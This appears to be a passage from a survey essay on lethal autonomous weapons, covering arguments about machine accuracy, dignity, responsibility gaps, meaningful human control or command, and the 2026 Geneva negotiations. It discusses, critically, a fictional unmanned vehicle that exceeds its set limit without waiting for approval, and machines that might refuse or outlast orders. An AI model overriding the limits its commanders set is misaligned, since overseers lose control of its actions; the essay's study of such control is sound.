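The burden of proof that Heller and Cummings accept gives a better reason for stopping. Testers can check a program's answers on thousands of pictures of lorries, but they do not have thousands of wars to test it on, and nobody knows how a campaign would have gone under different orders. The higher the level of command, the harder it would be to certify that a machine was better at it. But if there were evidence that the machine was better, someone who thinks that the better judge should decide would have little reason to keep the human commander.

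### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Schwarz and Renic, who both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, agree that soldiers are flawed but object that Heller compares them with an "ideal machine entity". They trace two of his figures to companies with a commercial interest. He argued that machines recognise objects about as well as people, citing an accuracy of 94.78% from a Chinese company whose software sorts photographs of consumer products. His claim that a system could identify certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty came from a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

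Neither figure establishes much about a smoky street where people are trying to hide. Schwarz and Renic add that developers often train and test military systems on limited or unsuitable data, and that in battle the systems will encounter scenes unlike any in that data. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith".

Arkin's robot will not start a massacre in a rage, but people have also organised massacres calmly, so removing emotion may not remove atrocity. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, the same two scholars, Renic and Schwarz (2023), place autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing. They argue that these weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse.

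Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that company claims deserve suspicion, but replies that his argument never required machines to reach a particular level of accuracy. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers. He thinks this may happen fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If it never happens anywhere, he says, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He adds that training is also a problem for soldiers, since no exercise can expose a recruit to a realistic fear of death.

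Schwarz and Renic's evidence weakens Heller's forecast that machines will overtake soldiers, but not his claim about what should follow if they do. Heller defends the forecast by saying that machines are easier to improve than people. They probably are, but they could improve for decades and still be worse than soldiers. The burden of proof he proposes may also protect civilians less than it seems to, because it falls on the state that wants to use the weapon, and a state at war has strong reasons to find its own evidence sufficient.

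### Fewer deaths in each war, but perhaps more wars

Heller himself is most persuaded by the objection that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start. Voters in democracies tend to turn against wars in which many of their soldiers die, and robots would reduce those deaths. Heller thinks critics understate the problem. He cites experiments in which people also supported military action less when it killed more foreign civilians. A weapon that spared civilians would therefore weaken that restraint too, and he worries that making war more humane could make it endless.

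He still does not think this justifies a ban. A ban would send soldiers to die in the robots' place, including soldiers of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine. The objection also applies to high-altitude bombing, drones and even sniper rifles. Riesen makes a similar comparison and asks for evidence that autonomous weapons would be any different.

The effect may still be large even though earlier weapons had it too, and people who judge weapons by their consequences have to count it. In the invented example, letting the machine decide halves the wrongful strikes, but if safer wars led governments to propose more than twice as many strikes, there would be more wrongful ones than before. Any increase in proposed strikes would also raise the number of permissible ones, because the commander and the machine each make 855 permissible strikes per 1,000 proposed. Those strikes kill soldiers,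 and also civilians whose deaths the law does not count as excessive.

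## The view that a human must decide even when the machine is more accurate

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern their inaccuracy, and better software would answer them. It takes a different kind of objection to argue that a human must decide even if the machine would make 10 wrongful strikes and the commander 20. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill and when, even if autonomous weapons complied with the law of war and saved lives on average.

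### Handing over the decision to kill

Suppose a program reached the right verdict in more criminal cases than juries did. A defendant could still object to its convicting him, because a trial also gives him the right to have people consider his case and to argue that a rule does not fit it. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think attackers have a similar duty in war. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

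1. The law of war requires an attacker to consider whether taking these lives is justified, as well as to get the answer right.
2. Only someone who understands that duty, and can answer for how they carried it out, can take it on.
3. A commander can therefore pass the decision to a subordinate officer but not to a machine, however accurate the machine is.

On this view, the person deciding must have enough time, training and information to consider each target, which is impossible for someone who has a few seconds to approve each one on a list. Commanders may take advice from software, for example when it recognises clinics better than people do, as long as they make the decision themselves. But they will sometimes reject good advice, and anyone who defends this view has to accept the resulting deaths.

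The requirement that a human decide, even when the machine is more accurate, is hard to explain to the people who might be hit. A defendant benefits from a hearing because he can speak, call witnesses and appeal, but patients in a clinic that might be struck can do none of these things and never learn whether anybody considered their case. If the duty to deliberate exists to protect them, it seems odd to insist on it where it makes them more likely to die.

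Some defenders of the duty also question whether a machine could be "more accurate" at all. They argue that nobody has fixed in advance how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge is worth, and that people partly settle the matter by making such judgements. If so, there is no independent answer for the machine to get right. This argument is fairly persuasive about the bridge, but it doesn't apply to the clinic, because whether a building is a clinic doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

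### Respect for the person killed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), starts by conceding more to autonomous weapons than most of their critics do. He thinks that in a marked-off area with few civilians, when sent against submarines, aircraft or tanks, they might distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets even more reliably than people. One remaining difficulty is recognising an enemy who is out of the fight. A warship that has lost its guns and needs its whole crew to stay afloat is no threat, but on radar it may look like any other warship.

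Sparrow doubts, though, that doing better than soldiers is good enough. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. He thinks we can reasonably expect perfect compliance from soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it, because they are able and free to comply. This argument succeeds against negligent killing, but a commander who picks the weapon likely to make the fewest mistakes is not obviously negligent about the mistakes that remain. If he sends soldiers instead, he can foresee that they too will kill some people wrongly.

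The people at risk might prefer the more accurate weapon. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's much more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, since these civilians probably did nothing to cause the conflict and could choose only between dangers. He is right that their preference does not justify attacking. But if an attack will happen anyway, their preference still seems a good reason to use the means they fear less.

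Sparrow's own objection builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must express an attitude towards them as a person. A soldier who fires at a gunman and spares the bystander next to him is responding to something about each of them. A machine has no attitude towards either. If it makes the decision, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, and that seems deeply disrespectful.

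Sparrow sees a difficulty with this, because the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there either.

Leveringhaus develops this reply in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) by separating the programmer's decision that a weapon will attack enemy combatants from the weapon's choice of one combatant over another. He thinks the weapon's choice is no worse an indignity than a mortar shell landing near one soldier and not another, because in both cases somebody dies for being a combatant in the wrong place. A critic might object that the mortar crew at least understands what a life is worth, but Leveringhaus doubts that this was on the minds of the NATO pilots in the Kosovo war who bombed targets from 15,000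 feet without ever seeing them. He concludes that either many accepted ways of killing violate human dignity or autonomous killing does not.

His comparison works best for simple weapons such as mortar shells, which cannot turn away if they are falling towards a clinic. A weapon that can turn away chooses whether to kill as well as whom, and the better it judges, the less it resembles a shell. Sparrow similarly argues that the more advocates praise a robot's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the robot merely transmits an officer's intentions.

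Sparrow also has a version of the argument that works even if the robot is a tool. Soldiers must treat their enemies in ways that respect their humanity, and what counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings. For instance, mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but armies treat it as a crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for the value of a life. If so, using one is disrespectful, however accurate it is. He thinks this justifies a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

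Public feeling can change, and it may be mistaken. Leveringhaus warns against relying on the "yuck factor", because people are disgusted by some harmless things, such as laboratory-grown meat, and untroubled by some serious wrongs. It is also unclear what people object to. Sparrow cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, but the respondents may have expected robots to shoot the wrong people.

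An experiment could separate these explanations by telling one group that the machine would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, and telling another group nothing about its accuracy. If the first group objected almost as strongly as the second, that would support Sparrow's claim about respect. If the first group barely objected, the shared understanding he relies on would be largely a belief about accuracy. Even if both groups objected strongly, the result might reflect only the views of people who live far from any war.

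### Acting for the right reasons

Many people would be uneasy about sending a sociopath to war, even if he followed the law of war perfectly and made no more mistakes than his comrades. He would spare civilians because his orders told him to, but he would not care whether they lived. Similarly, a racist who has always wanted to kill members of some ethnic group might enlist when his country fights a just war against a state where they live. Even if he killed only lawful targets, he would be doing so for a terrible reason.

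Some philosophers use cases like these to argue against autonomous weapons. They hold that killing someone in war is fully justified only if the killer acts for the right reasons, such as the fact that the target is a combatant who threatens others. A machine may detect all the facts that make an attack permissible, but it does not act for reasons at all. They conclude that there is something wrong with letting it decide, even when it decides correctly.

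A machine has no hatred, so the racist is a poor model for it. The sociopath is a better one, but our unease about him may come partly from a suspicion that he will behave badly when nobody is watching. If the machine is a tool, the commander's reasons may be the ones that matter, and a commander who launches it because it is the least harmful way to stop an attack on a town has a good reason.

A landmine with good sensors and software might let children pass and explode only under soldiers. The argument also implies, awkwardly, that this mine is objectionable in a way that an ordinary one is not, because the smarter mine would be choosing whom to kill without having reasons. The argument's defenders accept this, but say that saving enough lives could outweigh the objection. So they have not shown that a human must decide when the machine is much more accurate.

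Leveringhaus makes a related argument about mercy. Soldiers have often not fired on the enemy, even when ordered to, and he thinks this ability to refuse distinguishes human agency from a machine's. Programming a weapon to recognise illegal orders would not fully answer him, because he is also concerned with lawful killings. Combatants have no right to be spared by their enemies, but sparing them may still be better, as when the snipers in Scharre's story spared the girl herding goats.

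Leveringhaus thinks that if nobody has a right to mercy, a large enough reduction in casualties could justify giving up the chance of it. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to replace soldiers with machines. He admits that earlier weapons already made it hard to have second thoughts, although a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button.

### A tool or a moral agent

A machine that lacks moral judgement should not decide who dies. Engineers might try to give it that judgement, but if they succeeded, the machine would no longer be a mere tool, and it would be wrong for a military to use it simply as one.

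Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that only an agent we can hold morally responsible should make decisions about life and death. Such an agent must have values and reason about them, feel, be capable of empathy, and know that it has something to lose if it is injured or ceases to exist. He makes exceptions for cases where a human confirms the target or where only the enemy could get hurt.

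His example appears to be the same case of the girl and the goats. He thinks the soldiers probably relied on compassion rather than an absolute rule against killing children, because the rules of war allow attacks on children in such circumstances and armies have carried them out. Compassion may well explain what the soldiers did, but a weapon with a strict rule against attacking children would have spared her too, without feeling any. That rule would not protect a frightened adult in the same position unless somebody had thought to add a rule for that case as well.

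In the second half of the dilemma, Zárdai objects that building a machine with its own moral judgement for war would be cruel to the machine. He assumes that anything with all of these capacities would also be conscious. We would be making a being that understands value much as we do and then sending it out to kill and be killed, which he compares to creating humans solely to fight wars. One could also object that such a machine might refuse to fight, or might fight only as it saw fit, so its commander could no longer rely on it. Zárdai's objection doesn't depend on this and would hold even if the machine were obedient and predictable.

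The second half of Zárdai's argument does not apply to a machine that recognises clinics better than its commander but feels nothing. The case against using that machine depends on the first half, and someone who cares mainly about wrongful strikes will deny that recognising a clinic requires a moral agent. Zárdai would reply that a decision to kill is never only a matter of recognition. This reply is more convincing when the weapon has to weigh lives against military advantage than when it has to read a roof marking.

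A compromise would be a machine that handles easy cases itself and calls a human for morally difficult ones. Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult case takes the same moral judgement as resolving it, so a machine we can't trust to do the second can't be trusted to do the first. The objection seems slightly too strong, since a simple program could call a human whenever it detects a child. But such a program could not flag a difficulty that nobody had anticipated.

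Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, worries most about machines that behave intelligently enough to seem to have a moral sense they lack. He compares them with teenagers, who can do many things adults do but are worse at recognising other people's emotions and controlling their own. The law therefore lets teenagers do less than they appear capable of. Schieman thinks militaries should treat autonomous weapons the same way, and cites the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Aegis can engage targets by itself, but it usually only recommends distant targets to an operator. The navy generally reserves full autonomy for the last moments before impact, when an incoming missile is also harder to confuse with an airliner.

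### Who answers for a wrongful strike

In 2007 Sparrow gave another argument that does not depend on how accurate the machine is. As Schieman reports it, war is just only if people can properly hold someone responsible for unjustified killings, and they could not do so when an autonomous weapon killed unjustly. The engineers did not foresee what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person, so better software would make the gap arise less often but would not close it.

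Schieman replies that commanders already answer for killings they did not choose. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, planned an attack in which he murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green remains fully guilty, but Schieman thinks his superiors share the blame because they should have known he could not be trusted to kill only combatants. The law supports this in principle, since a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes superiors liable if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was going to commit a war crime and did not do everything feasible to prevent it.

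Schieman applies the same standard to machines. The Captor, an American naval mine from the 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected what it classed as a Soviet submarine. It could not judge whether the two countries were at war or whether sinking the submarine was worth the risk. The navy had to make those judgements when it decided where and when to lay the mine, and it was responsible for keeping the mine away from civilian shipping. A commander would likewise be responsible for using an autonomous weapon where he should have known it would perform badly.

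But Green's superiors had plenty of warning. The case is harder when a weapon has passed its tests, is working within its limits, and kills someone through a mistake nobody could have foreseen. Schieman accepts that blaming the commander may be unfair and writes, "so much the worse for fairness". Sparrow asked whom we could fairly blame, so this does not really answer him.

Leveringhaus replies more convincingly that whoever launches an autonomous weapon knows it may do something unforeseen and chooses to expose other people to that risk. If the risk was unreasonable, that person is to blame for taking it. If it was reasonable, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake. The state can still compensate the victims. The United States paid families in Afghanistan after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot civilians there, even though he had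 left his base without permission and acted on his own.

Leveringhaus also questions whether a killing is permissible only if someone could take the blame for it. On one view of the ethics of killing, permissibility depends on whether the person killed was liable to attack, for instance because he was responsible for an unjust threat, and not on the killer's state of mind. Heller would probably deny that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks a weapon only carries out its operators' intentions, so the operators can answer for what it does.

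### Overruling a machine that was right

If a human must make the decision, that person will sometimes follow a machine that is wrong and sometimes overrule one that is right. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), holds that the commander answers for the result either way. A ship's captain who is asleep during a collision is still responsible for the ship, and delegating a task to software, like delegating it to a crew, does not transfer responsibility. Filler equates trusting an algorithm without question with ordering an attack based on an unverified report, and holds that commanders should not give lethal tasks to a system unless they can explain when and why it is reliable.

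Filler thinks refusing the machine's help can also be wrong. A commander who knowingly relies on a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is available has accepted harm that he could foresee and avoid, even though he may feel that his conscience is clear. Filler calls this a form of "dirty hands", the term philosophers use when every choice open to a leader involves doing some wrong.

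Filler's point is about choosing a method, but it also applies to a single strike. If the software identifies a building as a clinic and the commander destroys it anyway, he can't defend himself by saying that a human made the decision. But Filler also writes that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. A commander who overrules a machine he has no good reason to trust may therefore be acting responsibly, even if the machine turns out to be right.

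In the invented example, the commander would make 56 strikes that the machine would not, and 40 of them are permissible. He would therefore be right five times in seven if he ignored the machine's objections, so it would be harsh to call him reckless just for overruling a better judge. But the other 16 strikes make up most of his 20 wrongful ones. Since the objections are correct two times in seven and people may die if he ignores them, he should at least check again if he has time. If he doesn't, he deserves blame for that, even when the strike turns out to be permissible.

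Investigators might blame an officer more for overruling a correct recommendation than for following a mistaken one. Filler notes that AI systems can keep detailed records of the information they considered and the options they rejected. Those records could be used against an officer who overruled the machine, while one who followed it could cite its recommendation in his defence. Cautious officers might then approve whatever the machine proposed. In that case a human would still formally make the decision, but the people who insist on a human decision would have gained very little.

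### Leveringhaus on unpredictability

Leveringhaus thinks none of the arguments from responsibility, dignity or human agency is decisive, including his own, but he accepts the objection that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. He expects militaries to build them mainly to attack tanks, submarines and radar stations, so he worries most about accidents. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian on the way to its target, or a submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. If a child throws a rock at a robot that learns from experience, the robot might learn to treat children as threats. He considers it reckless to use these weapons for now, except in a few settings such as very remote areas.

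Leveringhaus acknowledges that soldiers are unpredictable too. He answers that machines could not replace soldiers in every task, so human error would continue alongside machine error. He also thinks that machines are unlikely to perform better than people with current technology, and that an armed system can do far more damage than any single soldier.

Unlike the other objections, this one does not grant that the machine is more accurate, because it includes a claim about present performance. In the invented example, nobody can predict which 10 of the machine's strikes will be wrongful, or which 20 of the commander's. If testing had firmly established both figures for the conditions of the attack, relying on the commander would look more reckless. Leveringhaus's objection is much stronger when nobody has established the figures. It also keeps some force if the machine is better on average,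 because a fault in shared software could make every copy of a weapon fail in the same way on the same day, while commanders are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

He raises another problem that accuracy would not solve. A weapon operating beyond anyone's control may be hard to switch off when the war ends. He compares it to a landmine, except that it might stay far more ready to fight. An autonomous submarine that never mistook a merchant ship for a warship could still sink a warship after a ceasefire if news of it had not reached the submarine.

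## The view that humans should command purposes and limits, not each strike

Some philosophers and military writers think that humans can stay in charge of an autonomous weapon without approving each strike, as long as it serves a purpose that people have chosen and stays within limits that people have set. For example, an autonomous submarine that might go on hunting after a ceasefire is less dangerous if its commander has told it to stop after three days. The commander could also confine it to one strait and allow it to attack only warships of a certain class.

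Armies already treat officers much this way. A general may tell a colonel to hold a ridge until Friday and not to shell the monastery below it, and leave everything else to him. The general still commands the operation even though the colonel decides where the guns go. But the colonel also understands many things the general never mentioned, such as that he should not shell the hospital. A machine has only what its designers and commander have put into it, so they have to spell out limits that an officer would already understand.

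### Tracking human reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for a weapon to be under human control. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if whatever led them to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may know that he ought to help a stranger in trouble outside and still be unable to leave the house. We excuse him because his fear doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which its commander acts, and they apply the same two conditions to it.

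The first condition, tracking, requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If there were children at the target, the weapon would detect them, and it would hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so. If the people there were young men carrying explosives, it would respond to that as well.

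Tracking therefore depends on what the weapon would do in other circumstances, as well as on what it actually does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could pass all its tests in the same way if every tank in them were parked under trees, so a good test score, which human certification relies on, is weaker evidence of control than it seems. The two philosophers accept that no system will respond correctly every time and that somebody will have to set a reasonable threshold, but they do not say how high it should be.

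This condition handles the clinic case well. The commander orders the building destroyed partly because he thinks it is a warehouse, and he has a strong reason not to bomb patients. If the weapon recognises that the building is a clinic and holds fire, it disobeys his order but still responds to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could therefore count the weapon as under control, while someone who equates control with obedience would say that control had failed.

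### Tracing the weapon's behaviour to a person

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

That person does not have to be making decisions when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink knowing he would drive. A commander's responsibility can likewise trace back to the launch, or to the planning before it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics such as Peter Asaro, who think an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

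They also disagree with Mark Roorda, who argues that a commander keeps enough control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. They cite former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the staff could deactivate it in time, how well its operators are trained, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Requiring a general to consider all of this does not ensure that he can.

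Control can fail even when everybody means well. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon performs badly in rain but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept responsibility for using it but have had too little training to know about the rain. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but no single person has both parts of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such a case leaves a responsibility gap. Better training could close this gap, but it would not help with a mistake that nobody was in a position to understand.

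In 2018 they thought existing robots could not track the considerations the law of war requires, and that an unsupervised attack in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They left open that later weapons might meet that standard if militaries restricted them to suitable operations. Part of the solution may be to choose where a weapon operates. A self-driving car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. A naval drone that cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat might be acceptable in a strait closed to fishing.

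### Whose reasons the weapon should serve

Tracking requires the weapon to respond to human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, as long as it sufficiently follows other people along the chain, such as its designers or legislators. They think a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, even if its owner interprets them eccentrically. By analogy, a weapon might follow the state's interpretation of the law of war over its commander's.

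They also describe a commander who knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They think both conditions are met, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she is clearly to blame. Saying the weapon was out of control would give her an excuse she does not deserve, though it may seem strange to describe the weapon's behavior as tracking moral reasons. As they point out, meaningful human control is not enough to make a weapon's actions right.

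Suppose a commander thinks destroying a bridge is worth ten civilian deaths, but the defence ministry's lawyers have told the engineers to treat more than five as excessive for such a bridge. If the weapon follows the lawyers' limit, humans still control it, but the commander does not. If he knew about the limit, he can at least predict that the weapon will hold fire, even though he wants it to strike. If the weapon follows the commander instead, the lawyers' limit has no effect whenever he disagrees with it.

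The obvious solution is to rank the limits. Lawyers and senior officers would set the outer ones, and the commander could tighten them for a particular mission but not loosen them. Rules of engagement already restrict soldiers in roughly this way. Ranking settles whose limit applies, but the limit still has to be applied, and a limit of five deaths is of little use if the weapon cannot determine how many people are on the bridge.

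### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful human command* (2026), Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad and colleagues argue that "control" is the wrong word for what commanders should have over autonomous machines. They take "control" to mean that an operator supervises the machine directly and can intervene. They see little sense in acquiring an autonomous system and then restricting it until it can hardly act by itself. Like MacIntosh, they also object that constant supervision slows the machine and depends on a radio link.

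Hepworth and colleagues propose using mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of a mission, the result he wants and how much risk he will accept, and his subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues admit that this doesn't transfer perfectly to machines, because officers and soldiers come to trust each other through shared experience, but a machine cannot trust its commander, even if he has confidence in it. They don't expect anyone to predict everything the machine will do, but they want designers to give it constraints and preferences similar to the ethical, legal and military considerations that shape the commander's own decisions.

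A fictional medical evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander gives spoken orders to an unmanned ground vehicle, which proposes three routes to the field hospital. He chooses one partly under trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do.

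The vehicle first slows down because it is raising too much dust. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so it carries on and sends the commander a short report. Then it comes to a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%. It tries to notify him but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. He gets the message when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle exceeded a limit to serve the commander's larger aim. The result is hard to object to, but the order for the hospital drive did not say whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, and the vehicle treated the limit as less important than the purpose. If a weapon treated the edge of its permitted area the same way, approval would come after people were dead. Anyone who applies mission command to weapons therefore has to specify which limits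 the weapons may exceed for the mission and which they may never exceed, a distinction the vehicle's orders did not make.

### Orders written in advance

*Meaningful human command* (2023), the earlier work in which Devitt introduced the phrase, has a different emphasis. It is about how anyone can be responsible for a weapon that a person cannot usefully watch. Some weapons react too fast for anyone to follow. Others cross the deep ocean for weeks, and the operator's attention drifts because almost nothing happens. A swarm may do too many things at once for a person to follow.

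Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. It would record what a commander authorises a weapon to do in situations the commander will not be able to follow. Before signing it, commanders would work with the weapon in exercises, trials and simulations. Simulations would slow down a very fast weapon so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a very slow one so that they did not get bored.

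Devitt begins with Asaro's requirement that people who decide to use lethal force have time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable. Devitt accepts this standard but would move the deliberation to before the mission. That is a fairly good reply to the complaint that an operator with a few seconds for each target isn't really deciding. It also produces a written directive that investigators can check if something goes wrong. Devitt does not say what the directive should permit or forbid, because that would depend on the weapon. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough.

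The analogy with medicine has two weaknesses. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the people a weapon might kill have not agreed to anything. An advance directive also may not fit the illness the patient eventually gets. That is partly why many patients also name a relative to speak for them, but a weapon that has lost radio contact has nobody to consult.

### The American directive

American military policy has taken a similar approach for years. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve individual strikes. The Congressional Research Service, which still treated the directive as American policy in 2026, explains that human judgement here means broader human involvement in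 decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. This is close to commanding purposes and limits, with an added rule for when the weapon cannot stay within the limits. Unlike the vehicle in the evacuation story, the weapon may not continue on its own authority and ask for approval afterwards.

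"Intentions" has the same ambiguity as "reasons". A commander who misreads a map and orders a strike on a clinic, thinking it is a warehouse, intends to hit that building and also intends to hit a warehouse. A weapon cannot do both, and the directive gives engineers no guidance on which intention the weapon should follow. The rule about breaking off does not help, because it would still allow the weapon to destroy the clinic within the set time and area.

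### The text agreed in Geneva

Member states of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. On 4 September 2026, their group of experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements for a possible international instrument. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it.

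For most of the negotiations, the drafts centred on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The idea was that the amount and timing of human involvement should depend on the circumstances, so a gun that shoots down missiles at sea would need less than a drone over a town. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair asked delegations whether the phrase allowed people to sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. If so, a commander could satisfy it by setting limits in advance.

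The wording seems to have changed at the end. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair summarised the adopted text as requiring "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. Other United Nations transcripts show that Turkey used the same phrase just before the adoption and that Greece accepted it as new wording. "Context-appropriate" had apparently been dropped, and "human" now described only the judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from earlier that week, had asked states to attach "human" to both words. The difference could matter because somebody might argue that "control" without "human" includes limits that only software enforces.

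Turkey did not think the text required constant direct human control, and it denied that these references set any legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. This is almost exactly the view that humans should command purposes and limits. But authorising self-protection in general terms is worrying, because it could mean either dodging a missile or firing at whoever launched it. If the weapon fired back, it would be attacking someone no human had listed as a target.

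ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a ban, in the group's July 2026 draft, on using autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also required testing in realistic and variable environments, and required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Parts of the draft were later dropped. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, though it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

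### The review conference of November 2026

Early on 21 November, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to spend two years producing an instrument. Anews reports that a group of experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

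Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that existing law fully covered these weapons and it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important but thought each state should choose what form that control takes. Under that position, a state could describe even very loose limits as human control.

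Many more states want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 that were ready to start negotiating from the experts' text, and 163 voted in October for a United Nations resolution calling for negotiations. At the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). But the conference decides by consensus, so a large majority was not enough.

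The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It says it is hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

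The July draft had removed the rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC wants it restored. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are on it, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. The rule would also restrict commanders, who could no longer send autonomous weapons against a school that the enemy was using as a headquarters, even when they could lawfully attack it by other means.

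The ICRC's proposals also amount to commanding by limits, though a treaty would set some of the limits and no commander could remove those. The proposals would make surprises rarer, because a tank's status as a lawful target changes less often than a bus's, and a person's changes most often.

### A mission with limits, and a case that nobody foresaw

Suppose a commander has to stop a column of tanks from reaching a river before dawn. He sends a group of loitering drones and writes their orders in advance. They may attack only tanks and self-propelled guns of three types, in a strip of farmland eight kilometres long that stops short of a village, between 2:00 and 3:30 in the morning. They may attack at most eight times. A drone must break off if it detects anyone on foot within 100 metres of the target, loses track of its position, or cannot see the target clearly. If it loses radio contact,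 it may carry on within these limits until 3:30 and must then land and disarm itself.

The commander knows what kind of target the drones will hit, where and when, though not which individual tanks. His staff can check the day before whether anyone lives on the farmland. The drones won't attack a tank that drives into the village, and they will break off if a farmer comes out with a torch. These limits give the commander rule predictability, and they make the drones safer without requiring them to understand much.

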